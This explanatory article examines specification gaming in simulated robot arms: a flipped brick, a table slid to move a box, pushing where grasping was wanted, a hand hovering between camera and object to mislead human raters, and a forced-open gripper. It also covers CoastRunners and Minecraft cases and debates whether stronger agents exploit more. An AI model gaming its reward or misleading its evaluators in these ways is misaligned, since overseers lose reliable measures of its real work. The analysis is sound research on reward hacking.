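# What simulated robot manipulation exploits show about more capable AI agents

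## How a simulated arm is trained, and the two readings of its exploits

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with grasping, moving and assembling objects. A robot arm can learn these skills through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Real arms are slow and easy to break, so researchers often run this trial and error in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how joints, fingers and objects move and collide.

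Simulated arms have sometimes learned to score highly without doing the intended task. In OpenAI Gym, a public collection of training tasks, an arm that was supposed to move a block on a table moved the table instead. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) reports an arm that flipped a toy brick instead of picking it up. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated hand, trained on human viewers' judgments, that hovered between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Other arms have pushed objects they were supposed to grasp. Alex Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, relayed two more cases secondhand. In one, an arm knocked over an unanchored table, which brought the target point to its fingertips. In the other, a hand punched in a nail it was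 supposed to hammer.

An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the written objective without doing the intended task. The general term is specification gaming, and many researchers use "reward hacking" to mean the same thing. People who know these cases well disagree about whether such exploits teach us anything about more capable AI agents.

### Trial and error, step by step

In the brick experiment, which is typical, Popov and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind simulated an arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. The task was to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. At every step, a neural network received the angles and speeds of the joints, the positions of the two bricks and their distances from the gripper, and output nine numbers that set the speeds of the joints and fingers. The network's learned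 rule for turning observations into actions is called the policy.

At first the policy's movements are useless. The program adds random noise to each action so the arm keeps trying variations, and it stores what the policy observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next. A second network, the critic, learns from these records to estimate the total reward that will follow a given action in a given situation. Training then nudges the policy towards actions the critic rates higher. The updated policy generates new records, and the cycle repeats, in this case for several million steps.

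The goal of training is to maximise a sum over the whole attempt, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Many small rewards can therefore outweigh a large one. For example, 0.25 on each of a hundred steps adds up to far more than a single reward of 1. The designer's intention enters this loop only through the rewards, apart from the choice of starting positions and of what the arm can sense and do.

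The reward function is the rule that computes the arm's reward. The simplest kind, called a sparse reward, gives 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise. Someone has to define "done" in code, and that test is the success check. For grasping, Popov and colleagues counted the brick as held once it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that only a successful grasp could put it there. The designer wants the arm to hold the brick, but the check measures only the brick's height, so it works only as long as the brick can't get that high without being held.

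### Why designers pay for partial progress

With a sparse reward, the arm learned to grasp a brick and to stack one that started in its gripper, but it learned nothing on the full task. An arm that moves at random will almost never close on a brick, lift it, carry it to the other brick and set it down in line. Until it does, every stored reward is zero, so the critic can't learn to rate one action above another and the policy can't improve. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives this difficulty as the reason practitioners rarely train on success alone.

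The usual remedy is a shaping reward, which is extra reward for partial progress. Popov and colleagues gave a reward of 0.25 for grasping a brick and 1 for finishing the stack, and the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. When they added 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, the arm learned to grasp much sooner but then stopped improving. It mastered the full task only after they added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second. The trained policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

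In the same study, the arm also learned the task from the sparse reward without shaping when its attempts began at points along the path of an arm that could already do it. This method needs a competent controller or a human demonstrator, which a designer may not have for a new task.

Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In a safe form called potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation a score Φ and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation) to the agent's reward at each step, so the agent loses by backing away from the brick whatever it gained by approaching it. When these extra rewards are summed over an attempt, the intermediate scores cancel. If the designer also fixes the final score at zero, the extra rewards come to the same total for every policy and cannot alter which one is best. The brick-stacking rewards were not potential-based, since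 the arm received them on every step it was near the brick or holding it. Popov and colleagues warn that shaping typically alters the solution, and they met several unexpected failures while designing their rewards, including the flipped brick.

The training reward is therefore a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants. A true reward measures what the designer wants and is used to judge the agent, not to train it. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking a "practical daily issue" and advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. This separation matters most when the success check also supplies the reward, because a fault in the check then corrupts both training and evaluation, and the recorded success rate does not reveal it.

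### The two readings and who holds them

Both sides agree that in each of these cases the objective or the simulated world failed to capture the task. They disagree about whether engineers will eventually run out of such mistakes to fix. On the bug reading, the exploits are ordinary design errors with no wider lesson, and engineers can find and fix them as they would in any other software. On the optimisation reading, the exploits show that, in general, a search for high scores will find unintended solutions wherever the written objective allows them, and that a better search will find more.

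Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, set out the optimisation reading in 2020. They argue that when the objective is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. As algorithms improve, the same mistake therefore has worse consequences, so designers have to improve at least as fast as agents do. Dharna, Lu and colleagues take the same view in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), and also argue that retraining a model after each newly found exploit cannot reliably prevent the next one.

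Both works collect cases as evidence, about 60 in the earlier and 26 in the later. Neither collection can be used to estimate how often such cases occur, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The two works also aren't fully independent, because Victoria Krakovna co-wrote both.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) makes an older version of the argument by comparing reward hacks to software bugs. It argues that a workable hack of the reward becomes more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex, just as bugs become more likely in a more complex program. If that is right, calling an exploit a bug gives little reason to expect fewer exploits from more complex agents.

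No named roboticist has made a comparable statement of the bug reading, which is mostly stated by its opponents. Krakovna and colleagues raise the idea that exploits of simulator faults are amusing but irrelevant to the real world, then reject it. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to blame the designer, but reply that experienced researchers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions.

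Among practitioners, Irpan comes nearest to the bug reading. He found it "blindingly obvious" that a badly specified reward produces strange behaviour, and was at first annoyed that anyone made much of it. He also considers reward hacking the exception. In his experience, the agent is far more often stuck in a poor local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different behaviour would earn more reward. His example is a simulated two-legged runner that learned to flip onto its back and push itself along. But his account doesn't fully support the bug reading, because he also writes that present-day examples of misspecified reward "happen all the time", and that tweaking rewards until the right behaviour emerges taught him nothing.

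Parts of the bug reading have prominent defenders, though none of them is discussing simulated arms. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, expect that people will often be able to correct misaligned reward functions incrementally, by trial and error, as signs of human concern appear. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a debate reported by The Next Web (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that one would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave out a mechanism for adding new terms to a machine's objective. The alignment researcher Jan Leike and colleagues write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that a better reward model can in principle solve the problem of agents gaming a misspecified reward. They leave open how many rounds of improvement that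 would take and whether each would come in time. A 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, directly disputes their view, predicting that the usual loop of spotting and fixing an agent's misbehaviour will eventually fail catastrophically.

### What each reading predicts

Stated this loosely, either reading can absorb almost any anecdote. Each becomes testable once it commits itself on particular questions.

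| Check | Bug reading | Optimisation reading |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the fault lie? | In an identifiable error in the simulator or the code | In a gap between objective and intention that is hard to foresee |
| What did the exploit earn? | Less than the intended behaviour | As much as the intended behaviour, or more |
| Did the repair hold? | Yes, and the matter ended there | No, or a new exploit followed |
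| Do stronger agents exploit more? | No, and better designers also see fewer exploits | Yes, or their exploits do more damage |
| Does the cause exist outside simulators? | No | Yes |

The code at fault in an exploit may be the reward or the simulated world. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from simulated worlds that let the agent do something it should not, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. An error in the simulated physics is confined to one program, but a reward that measures the wrong point on a brick would also train a real arm to do the wrong thing. A coding error behind an exploit is therefore consistent with both readings until it is clear which kind of error it was.

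The row on earnings is inferred from the others, and whether greater capability would fix the problem depends on it. If the intended behaviour would have earned more reward than the exploit, the arm was stuck in a local optimum, and a more capable learner should escape it, as the bug reading requires. If the exploit earned more, a more capable learner should find it sooner and keep using it. A video of a flipped brick is consistent with both cases, so distinguishing them requires the reward figures.

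A repair is a change to the reward, the success check or the simulator that removes a known exploit. It tests the two readings only if training then continues with at least as much search as before, because an arm that behaves well after a short retraining may not have had time to find the next loophole. Some repairs, however, are trivial. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played the video game *Pokémon Red* and stood watching animated flowers and water because each new frame counted as a discovery. The agent began exploring after its designer raised one threshold.

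Capability here means how well an agent can find and carry out high-scoring behaviour. Studies measure it in different ways, so a result about one measure may not apply to another. The bug reading also implies that competent designers get simple rewards right, and some direct evidence counts against this. Booth and colleagues found that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a small grid world in which an agent has to quench its thirst before it can eat, and should stay fed for as many steps as possible. Of these experts, 53% wrote rewards whose best policy departed from the task. Many had judged how good each action was on its own, although the algorithm would maximise the sum of the rewards. The study used a grid world rather than a robot arm, and it tested no novices, so it cannot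 show that skill makes no difference.

A physical arm has no physics engine whose faults it could exploit, but it still needs a reward function and some check of success. Where people or cameras judge success, the arm may be able to influence what they see. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the root problem is the designer's false assumptions about the world in which the agent acts, rather than faults in the simulator. Supporting that claim requires cases where there is no simulator but the false assumptions remain.

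## Establishing what the arm did and where the fault lay

Most accounts of these exploits are only a sentence or two long, and most readers find them in lists that other people compiled later. That is enough to convey that an arm flipped a brick, but rarely enough to establish whether a programmer measured the wrong point, the simulator allowed something it should not have, or the person judging the arm had a poor view. The bug reading and the optimisation reading differ on how much the source of the fault matters, so the details are worth recovering.

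Reconstructing an exploit starts with the earliest account by someone close to the training run. The reconstruction should establish the task as the designers described it, the reward or success check as they coded it, what the arm did, and the learning method. The reader usually has to infer which part was at fault by asking which single change would have kept the exploit from earning reward or passing the check.

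Often more than one change would fix an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe software agents that learned to fight skirmishes in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The agents ran out of the zone in which the learning program controlled them, and the game's built-in player took over and fought competently for them. The developers fixed this by altering the zone's boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a faulty environment. They note that if the developers had instead penalised leaving the zone, the same behaviour would have been classified as a faulty reward. The chosen repair is therefore not a reliable indication of the cause, and it helps to list the other possible repairs before deciding where the fault lay.

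### The flipped brick

Popov and colleagues mention the flipped brick in one clause of a sentence about failures they met while designing their rewards. They write that the arm flipped the brick "because it gets a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point". In the same sentence, they also mention an arm that gripped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking, and another that did not stack at all, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

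The arm was learning to stack bricks with a modified version of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a method that pairs a policy with a critic. The modifications allowed the networks to update up to 40 times from stored records for each new step of experience, and 16 simulated arms to contribute to the same policy.

The choice of reference point, the point on the brick whose height the program checks, explains most of what happened. Suppose the brick is h tall, ignoring its studs, and the program tracks the middle of its bottom face. If the brick's centre is at height z above the table and the brick leans at an angle θ, the tracked point is at height z − (h/2)cos θ. When the brick stands normally on the table, z is h/2 and θ is 0, so the tracked point is at height 0. When the brick lies upside down, z is still h/2 but cos θ is −1, so the tracked point is at height h, although the brick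 has not left the table. If the program had tracked the centre instead, turning the brick over would not have raised the measured height.

Popov and colleagues do not name the wrong point, however. Later accounts identify it as the bottom face. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the running list that goes with the 2020 essay by Krakovna and colleagues, one entry describes an agent rewarded for getting the bottom face above a certain height. The entry cites Popov and colleagues as the original source but credits Irpan's blog post for bringing the case to the list. In the essay itself, Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for the height of the bottom face, with no threshold. They present the flip as a failure to specify the finished stack. They suggest that a fuller specification would require the top face of the brick to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the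 top of the other brick.

The two versions involve different kinds of mistake. In the 2017 version, the designers knew what they wanted to measure but measured it from the wrong place. Correcting one coordinate removes the incentive, so the episode looks like an ordinary bug. In the 2020 version, the designers left conditions out of their description of success, and nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. This is much closer to the error described in the optimisation reading.

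The published rewards support the 2017 version. Popov and colleagues rewarded a completed stack separately from a grasp, and a brick lying upside down on the table is not a stack. If the rewards in use when the arm flipped the brick had the same parts, the flip satisfied the intermediate check for grasping but not the final check for stacking. In that case, the example shows little about how hard it is to define a finished stack. Krakovna and colleagues may still be right about the bottom face, since their account fits the behaviour and they worked at the same company as Popov and colleagues.

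Even with the reference point corrected, the check would measure the brick's height, not whether the arm had grasped it. Popov and colleagues wrote in their table of rewards that a brick 3 cm above the table "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The coding error broke that assumption in one way, but a corrected program would still depend on it. A program that tracked the brick's lowest point, which stays at table height in every resting position, would still reward an arm that tossed the brick or wedged it against its own fingers.

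### The moved table

The arm that moved the table came from FetchPush, one of a family of simulated tasks described in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) and released through OpenAI Gym. In FetchPush, a seven-joint arm modeled on a commercial one has to move a box to a target location on the table in front of it. At each step the arm receives a reward of 0 if the box is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. The success check uses the same test, which measures only the position of the box.

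A user named Chopra reported the exploit in 2018 as issue 920 on Gym's public problem tracker. The commonly repeated account comes from later lists, chiefly one sentence in *Specification Gaming Examples*. According to that entry, an arm learning to slide a block to a target with hindsight experience replay achieved the goal by moving the table itself. The entry gives no figures for how far the table moved or how many training runs ended this way.

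Hindsight experience replay lets an arm learn from a sparse reward without shaping. After a failed attempt, the program stores another copy of the record with the target changed to wherever the box ended up, and recalculates the reward so that the attempt counts as a success. Plappert and colleagues designed the Fetch tasks so that programs could recalculate rewards this way. If the arm accidentally shoved the table and the box moved with it, the program would therefore have recorded the shove as a successful way of moving the box.

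The policy's published observations make this even more likely. They include the position and speed of the gripper and the position, rotation and speed of the box, but nothing about the table. In these observations, a box sliding across a table and a box riding on a sliding table differ mainly in the gripper's position.

Moving the table counted as success because of how the program locates the target. Farama's *Push*, the current documentation from the organisation that now maintains the task, gives the positions of both the block and the target in global coordinates, a system that stays fixed when objects move. If the 2018 version did the same, sliding the table carried the block towards a stationary target.

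Defining the target relative to the table, so that the two move together, would replace this exploit with another. In Irpan's secondhand story, an arm knocked over an unanchored table, and the target apparently moved with the table and so reached the arm's fingertips. Anchoring the table would stop both exploits. The fault is therefore best described as lying in the simulated world, and more exactly in a table that could slide when the designers relied on it to stay put. The physics engine need not have made any error, since a real table that isn't bolted down will also slide if an arm pushes hard enough.

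The later lists do not explain how Gym's developers dealt with the table. Farama's version history for the task records a change of physics software and fixes to how the simulator resets between attempts and to starting positions that did not match the documentation, but nothing about the table. However, the history begins with version 1, and Chopra's report concerned version 0, so a repair made between the two would not appear in it.

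Unintended movement is not always an exploit, even in this task. Plappert and colleagues remark that the usual learned behaviour in FetchPush is a mixture of pushing and rolling. They named the task for pushing, but they don't object to the rolling. The check accepts the box whether the arm pushed it, rolled it or moved the table it sits on. Only the designers' idea of the task distinguishes moving the table from the other two, and the code does not include that idea.

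### Pushing where grasping was wanted

In FetchPickAndPlace, another task in the same family, the arm has "to grasp a box and move it to the target location" (Plappert et al.). As in the pushing task, the reward is 0 when the box is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. It does not depend on whether the fingers touch the box or whether the box leaves the table.

The target may be in the air or on the table. If it is on the table, the arm can succeed by pushing the box there with its fingers closed. Pushing also works for some targets in the air, because the box only has to come within 5 cm of the target. If the target is 3 cm above the height at which the centre of the box rests, a box on the table counts as delivered when its horizontal distance from the target is less than 4 cm, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. Only targets at least 5 cm above the resting height require the arm to lift the box.

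Plappert and colleagues put some targets on the table so that the arm could learn the task. Training on an earlier version relied on starting some attempts with the box already in the gripper, which they found unnecessary if the target was sometimes in the air and sometimes on the table. The table targets also make pushing a valid solution to part of a task that the designers describe as grasping. Farama's *Pick And Place*, the current documentation for this task, still allows the target in either place.

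In FetchPush, the designers faced the opposite problem and solved it differently. They wanted the arm to push the box, not grasp it, but the reward depended only on where the box ended up. They locked the gripper's fingers and left the reward alone, in effect acknowledging that the reward did not distinguish pushing from grasping.

Of the five cases, this is the least well documented as an event. The other four each have an identifiable report, or at least a named reporter, while accounts of arms that push instead of grasping describe a general type of behaviour without identifying a specific incident. The Fetch tasks show that a widely used check permits this behaviour, and they show which part of the set-up is responsible. They do not show that a particular arm pushed when its designers expected it to grasp, or that the designers were surprised. An arm that pushes towards low targets and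 lifts for high ones has arguably learned exactly what the task required. It can be said to exploit the check only if the designer needed the grasp itself, for example because the next stage of the work required the arm to be holding the object.

In this case, Plappert and colleagues used DDPG with and without hindsight experience replay. They tried each method with a reward of either 0 or −1 and with a dense reward, which changes continuously with distance from the target. They suspect that dense rewards bias a policy towards achieving the goal directly, when it might do better to take a proper grasp first. This is a conjecture about why one reward worked better than another, but it also suggests a plausible way that a distance-based reward could produce an arm that never learns to grasp.

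### The hand between the camera and the object

The reward for the hovering hand came from human judgments, not from a programmer. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about joint work with DeepMind, describes the method. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. In a grasping task, the simulated robot learned to put its hand in the viewers' line of sight instead of closing it on the object.

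The technical details come from the paper that accompanied the post. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), used clips of one to two seconds. Their reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If those numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

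e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices, with a small allowance for people who answer at random. If people consistently prefer clips in which the hand covers the object on the screen, training raises the total reward the model predicts for those clips. The allowance for random answers does not correct this, because everyone who watches from the same angle makes the same mistake. The policy then gets more reward for putting the hand there and produces more such clips, so viewers have more chances to approve them.

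Later works, including one by Krakovna and colleagues, often cite the paper as the source of this case. Its main text covers eight standard simulated-robot tasks, several Atari games and a few novel behaviours such as a backflip, but no grasping task. The first report is therefore the blog post, which gives the case two sentences and a short animation, and does not state how many comparisons the viewers made. The paper's simulated robots learned through trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The grasping robot probably did too, though the post does not name the algorithm.

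Retellings have changed what the viewer was asked to do. Dharna and colleagues write that a person judged whether the robot was holding the object. In the method that OpenAI describes, the person only chose the better of two clips. A viewer could prefer a hand near the object to a hand waving in empty space without concluding that the hand was holding anything. That choice would have been reasonable early in training, so the hovering could have begun with sensible preferences and become misleading only later, when viewers could no longer tell a near miss from a grasp.

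Retellings have also come to describe the behaviour in more strongly intentional terms. OpenAI already wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators". *Specification Gaming Examples* says the hand "pretends to grasp" the object in order to trick the evaluator, and Dharna and colleagues use the case to show that optimisation can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees". The set-up supports a weaker description. In the method Christiano and colleagues describe, the policy receives observations and predicted rewards, but no separate information about who is watching or what they believe. If viewers' errors raise the predicted reward for some behaviour, a policy that follows the reward will learn that behaviour without any representation of the viewers. Readers who take the case as an early example of an AI system planning to deceive are relying on the verbs in the retellings.

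The fault lay in the judge's view. A flat image from one angle shows depth poorly, and whether fingers have closed around an object depends partly on depth. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help viewers estimate depth. A second camera might also have helped, as might a contact reading from the simulator, which always tracks the positions of the fingers and the object.

A different fault can produce a similar result. *Specification Gaming Examples* also describes a robot that had to push an object onto a marker. Its reward came from a classifier, a program that had learned to recognise images of success. After the arm moved in a peculiar way, the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. More human judgments could have corrected this classifier, because anyone looking at the scene could have seen the failure, whereas more judgments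 of the hovering hand from the same camera would have reinforced the error.

### The gripper forced open

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which keep the better candidates from a population and vary them to make new ones. In one anecdote, Ecarlat and colleagues wanted a large collection of robot arm controllers that together would move a small box on a table to as many different places as possible.

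The researchers used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which divides the possible outcomes into cells, here the places where the box might end up, and looks for the best controller for each cell. It does not give a reward at each step or require a single policy to do everything. It keeps a controller that reaches a new cell or performs better than the previous best in a cell already reached. With a working gripper, the algorithm found ways to push the box, grasp it and even launch it into a basket.

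In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily and reach only a few places. Instead, the arm pushed the box towards its base and moved the closed gripper closer to the base too. It then swept the gripper quickly across the table, hitting the box hard enough to force the fingers apart. The box lodged between them, and the arm carried it to a wide range of positions.

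This case only loosely fits the definition of an exploit. The objective was to move the box to many places, and the arm did so. It got around a restriction that the experimenters had added, but this counts as an exploit only if moving the box without grasping it was part of the task. The distinction that Dharna and colleagues draw applies well here, since the objective may have been accurate while the environment allowed a means that its designers thought they had ruled out.

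*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* places the story under "unintended debugging", a category for cases where evolution reveals and exploits unknown software or hardware bugs, but it doesn't identify a bug in this case. The published account fits two explanations. The fingers may have yielded because the simulator handled a hard collision badly, in which case the fault lay in the simulated physics. Or the experimenters may have blocked the command to open the gripper but left its joints free to give way under force, as the fingers of a real, unpowered gripper might, in which case the fault lay in an incomplete restriction.

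Two neighbouring stories in the collection show the difference between a fault in the simulated physics and a mistake in setting up the robot. In one, simulated swimming creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. This was clearly a physics fault, because a crude numerical method accumulated errors when parts moved fast and so gave the creatures free energy. In the other, someone changing the simulator accidentally disabled the main motor of a simulated arm, and the arm learned to turn its whole body by whipping its elbow round. The anecdote gives no reason to doubt the physics of that swing. To judge which case the gripper more closely resembles, one would need to know how much force the disabled fingers should have resisted and how much they met.

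*Specification Gaming Examples* also makes the sourcing look more direct than it is. It lists a 2015 paper by Ecarlat and colleagues as the original source, but Lehman and colleagues cite that paper for the experiments with the working gripper and introduce the disabled gripper as a follow-up, with a video. Their account, published three years after that paper, is the fullest in general circulation.

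### Which faults were plain design errors

A design error, in the plain sense, is a part of the set-up that did not work as its designers intended, so correcting it restores their design rather than changing it. The flipped brick qualifies on Popov and colleagues' account, because they call the reference point wrong. The moved table also qualifies if the later lists are accurate, since a task about pushing a box across a table assumes that the table stays still. The forced gripper probably qualifies, because the experimenters meant the fingers to stay shut, although nobody has published the mechanism.

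The remaining two do not. In FetchPickAndPlace, the check works as documented, but an arm can pass it by pushing the object without grasping it. To prevent this, a designer would have to redefine the task. In the grasping experiment with human viewers, the camera, the reward model and the learning algorithm could all have worked as intended, but the designers wrongly assumed that a person watching the screen could recognise a grasp.

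"Plain" describes the kind of error and doesn't mean it was easy to foresee. Lehman and colleagues warn that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and a sliding table seems obvious mainly to people who have already read about it. The cases also differ in where the fault lay. The bug explanation fits the brick and the table well and may fit the gripper. It fits the hovering hand much less well, because no line of code was wrong, and the same is true of pushing, because the check left out the part of the task that mattered.

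| Case | What earned the score | Learning method | Faulty part | Plain design error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped brick | Height of one point on the brick, as a sign of grasping | Modified DDPG | Reward term | Yes |
| Moved table | Box within 5 cm of the target | Hindsight experience replay | Simulated world: the table could slide | Yes, if later lists are accurate |
| Pushing instead of grasping | Box within 5 cm of the target | DDPG, with or without hindsight experience replay | Success check | No |
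| Hand between camera and object | Predicted human preference between clips | Reward learned from comparisons, probably with TRPO | Judge's view | No |
| Gripper forced open | New places reached by the box | MAP-Elites | Simulated physics or an incomplete restriction | Probably |

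## Comparing the exploit's reward with that of the intended behaviour

If a designer trains a better learner on the same faulty training reward, the exploit may disappear or become more common. The outcome depends largely on whether the exploit or the intended behaviour would earn more of that reward in total over an attempt.

An exploit that earns less reward than the intended behaviour is a local optimum, which a better learner should leave. If the exploit earns more, better optimisation leads towards it, and even an arm that already does the task properly may switch to it. If the two earn the same, the reward favours neither, and the arm will tend to learn whichever is easier to find and repeat.

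None of the published accounts of the five manipulation cases gives total rewards for both the exploit and the intended behaviour. For the flipped brick and the moved table, the reward rules are detailed enough to work out plausible totals.

### A flipped brick earns less than a stack

Popov and colleagues do not report the reward weights in use when the arm flipped the brick. The figures here are therefore an illustration, calculated over 150 steps with the published weights of 0.25 per step for a grasp and 1.00 per step for a stack, and without the small discount on later rewards.

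An arm that flips the brick at step 20 and leaves it there collects 0.25 per step for 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. An arm that grasps the brick at step 20 and stacks it at step 50 collects 7.5 while holding it and 100 afterwards, or 107.5 in total. The second total is realistic, since Popov and colleagues note that policies averaging more than 100 stacked the bricks robustly. The most complete version of their reward also rose from 0.25 towards 0.5 per step as the held brick approached the other one. If a flipped brick counted as held and lay in the best possible place, the flip would still earn at most 65, far less than stacking.

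With these numbers, the flip is a local optimum, but whether it earns less than stacking depends on the length of the attempt. If a slower arm grasped the brick only at step 40 and stacked it at step 70, the flip would earn more in any attempt shorter than 77 steps. A designer who shortened the attempts to save computing time could therefore make good learners prefer an exploit they would otherwise abandon, even with the reward unchanged.

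Whether stacking earns more than holding the brick also depends on the arm's skill. The arm that never stacked, because it would have lost its grasping reward first, is an example. Suppose 100 steps remain and a failed attempt leaves the brick out of reach. Holding on earns 25, while letting go earns 100 multiplied by the chance of success, so letting go is better only if the arm succeeds more than one time in four. An unskilled arm therefore gets more reward by holding on, even though it needs to try stacking to get better at it.

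Popov and colleagues came close to testing whether such an arm is merely stuck. They kept the reward under which arms had learned only to grasp, but started some attempts with the brick already in the gripper. Some of the arms then learned the whole task. Stacking had always earned more reward, but the arms had lacked experience of it. This supports the idea that arms can move on from behaviour that earns little reward. However, the improvement came from the designers' change to the starting position rather than from a stronger learning algorithm, and the experiment did not test the arm that flipped its brick.

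The flip would also belong in a different class if the reward had risen with the height of the brick's bottom face, as the 2020 essay by Krakovna and colleagues describes. Ignoring the studs, that face is as high when the brick lies upside down on the table as when it is stacked correctly on the other brick. If the reward applied only after the arm had let go, flipping and stacking would earn the same reward. Balancing the brick upside down on the other brick would double the height and earn more than either, so a better learner would move towards this new exploit. The two accounts of the incident therefore lead to opposite predictions about capability, although they differ by a few words.

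### A moved table can tie with a push or beat it

In FetchPush, the arm is supposed to push a block to a target and keep it there indefinitely, according to Farama. The arm receives −1 at every step unless the block is within 5 cm of the target. An attempt lasts 50 steps, or two seconds, and does not end when the block arrives, so the total reward is minus the number of steps the block spends more than 5 cm from the target.

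Suppose a competent push brings the block to the target after 15 steps and earns −15. A shove that slides the table and brings the block there after 15 steps also earns −15. A shove that takes only 10 steps earns −10, which is more than the push, and one that takes 25 earns −25, which is less. If the table keeps sliding, so that the block reaches the target after 10 steps and slides out again 5 steps later, the shove earns −45. These timings are invented, since nobody has published the speed of the table in the reported case. They show that the same exploit can fall into any of the three classes, depending on friction, the arm's strength and the weight of the table. The dense version of the reward would not change this, since it also depends only on where the block is.

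When the intended push and the table shove earn equal reward, which one the arm learns depends heavily on early luck. An arm that happens to shove the table in its first attempts will store those successes and learn to repeat them, and switching to the push would earn it no more reward. Greater capability has no predictable effect, because a better learner could settle on either behaviour. However, a small difference is enough to break an exact tie. With a penalty at every step, a behaviour that is one step faster earns more, so continued optimisation favours whichever of the two the arm can speed up further.

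The arm can also vary its behaviour between attempts, because the target changes each time and the policy receives its position. Suppose shoving delivers the block in 10 steps for half of the targets and fails for the rest, while pushing always takes 15 steps. An arm that always shoves then averages −30, one that always pushes averages −15, and one that shoves where shoving works and pushes elsewhere averages −12.5. The best policy under this reward is therefore mostly competent but uses the exploit selectively, and a designer who watched only a few attempts might miss the exploit.

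The same reasoning applies, more loosely, to two of the other cases. An arm that pushes a box it was meant to grasp saves the time of closing its fingers, so it may earn slightly more when the target is on the table, but it earns much less when the target is high in the air. The hand that hovered in front of the camera would earn the same reward as a real grasp if viewers could not tell the two apart, and hovering is much easier to learn.

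Outside manipulation, one documented exploit earned more reward than the intended behaviour. Dharna and colleagues recount how OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average. The researchers reported that finishing the course normally could not have matched its score. A more capable agent trained on the same score would therefore have had no incentive to return to racing.

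A researcher with the original code could easily check whether any known exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour. They would replay the exploit and a demonstration of the intended behaviour in the same simulator, then add up the training reward for each.

### Items that were never crafted

An experiment in *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools, provides some evidence that a better-prepared agent avoids an exploit that earns less reward than the intended behaviour. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing. They then used reinforcement learning to train it towards making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game.

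Because a diamond pickaxe is hard to obtain, the agent also earned rewards for the items that lead up to it. A crafting table and a wooden pickaxe earned 1 each. All the wooden and stone items together could earn 8, the iron items another 12, and diamonds added more. The reward was meant to follow the order in which a human player would progress.

Dharna and colleagues describe how an agent gained reward for items it had not made. If it clicked on an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory before the ingredients had moved into place, the item appeared among its possessions. The agent could not use this phantom item and had used no ingredients to get it, but the reward function counted it as obtained. A phantom crafting table therefore earned 1, just as a real one did. Over the whole game, however, the exploit earned far less than real crafting, because a player needs a real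 table to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to reach most of the remaining rewards.

This happened when reinforcement learning began from the network trained on the full range of videos, but not when Baker and colleagues first trained that network further on about 3,000 hours of video from the opening minutes of games, when players routinely make real tables and simple tools. The agent with the extra training reached a total reward of about 25, compared with about 13 for the agent without it. Dharna and colleagues infer that once an agent can regularly reach the more valuable items, it will abandon the trick as a dead end, even if it finds it again.

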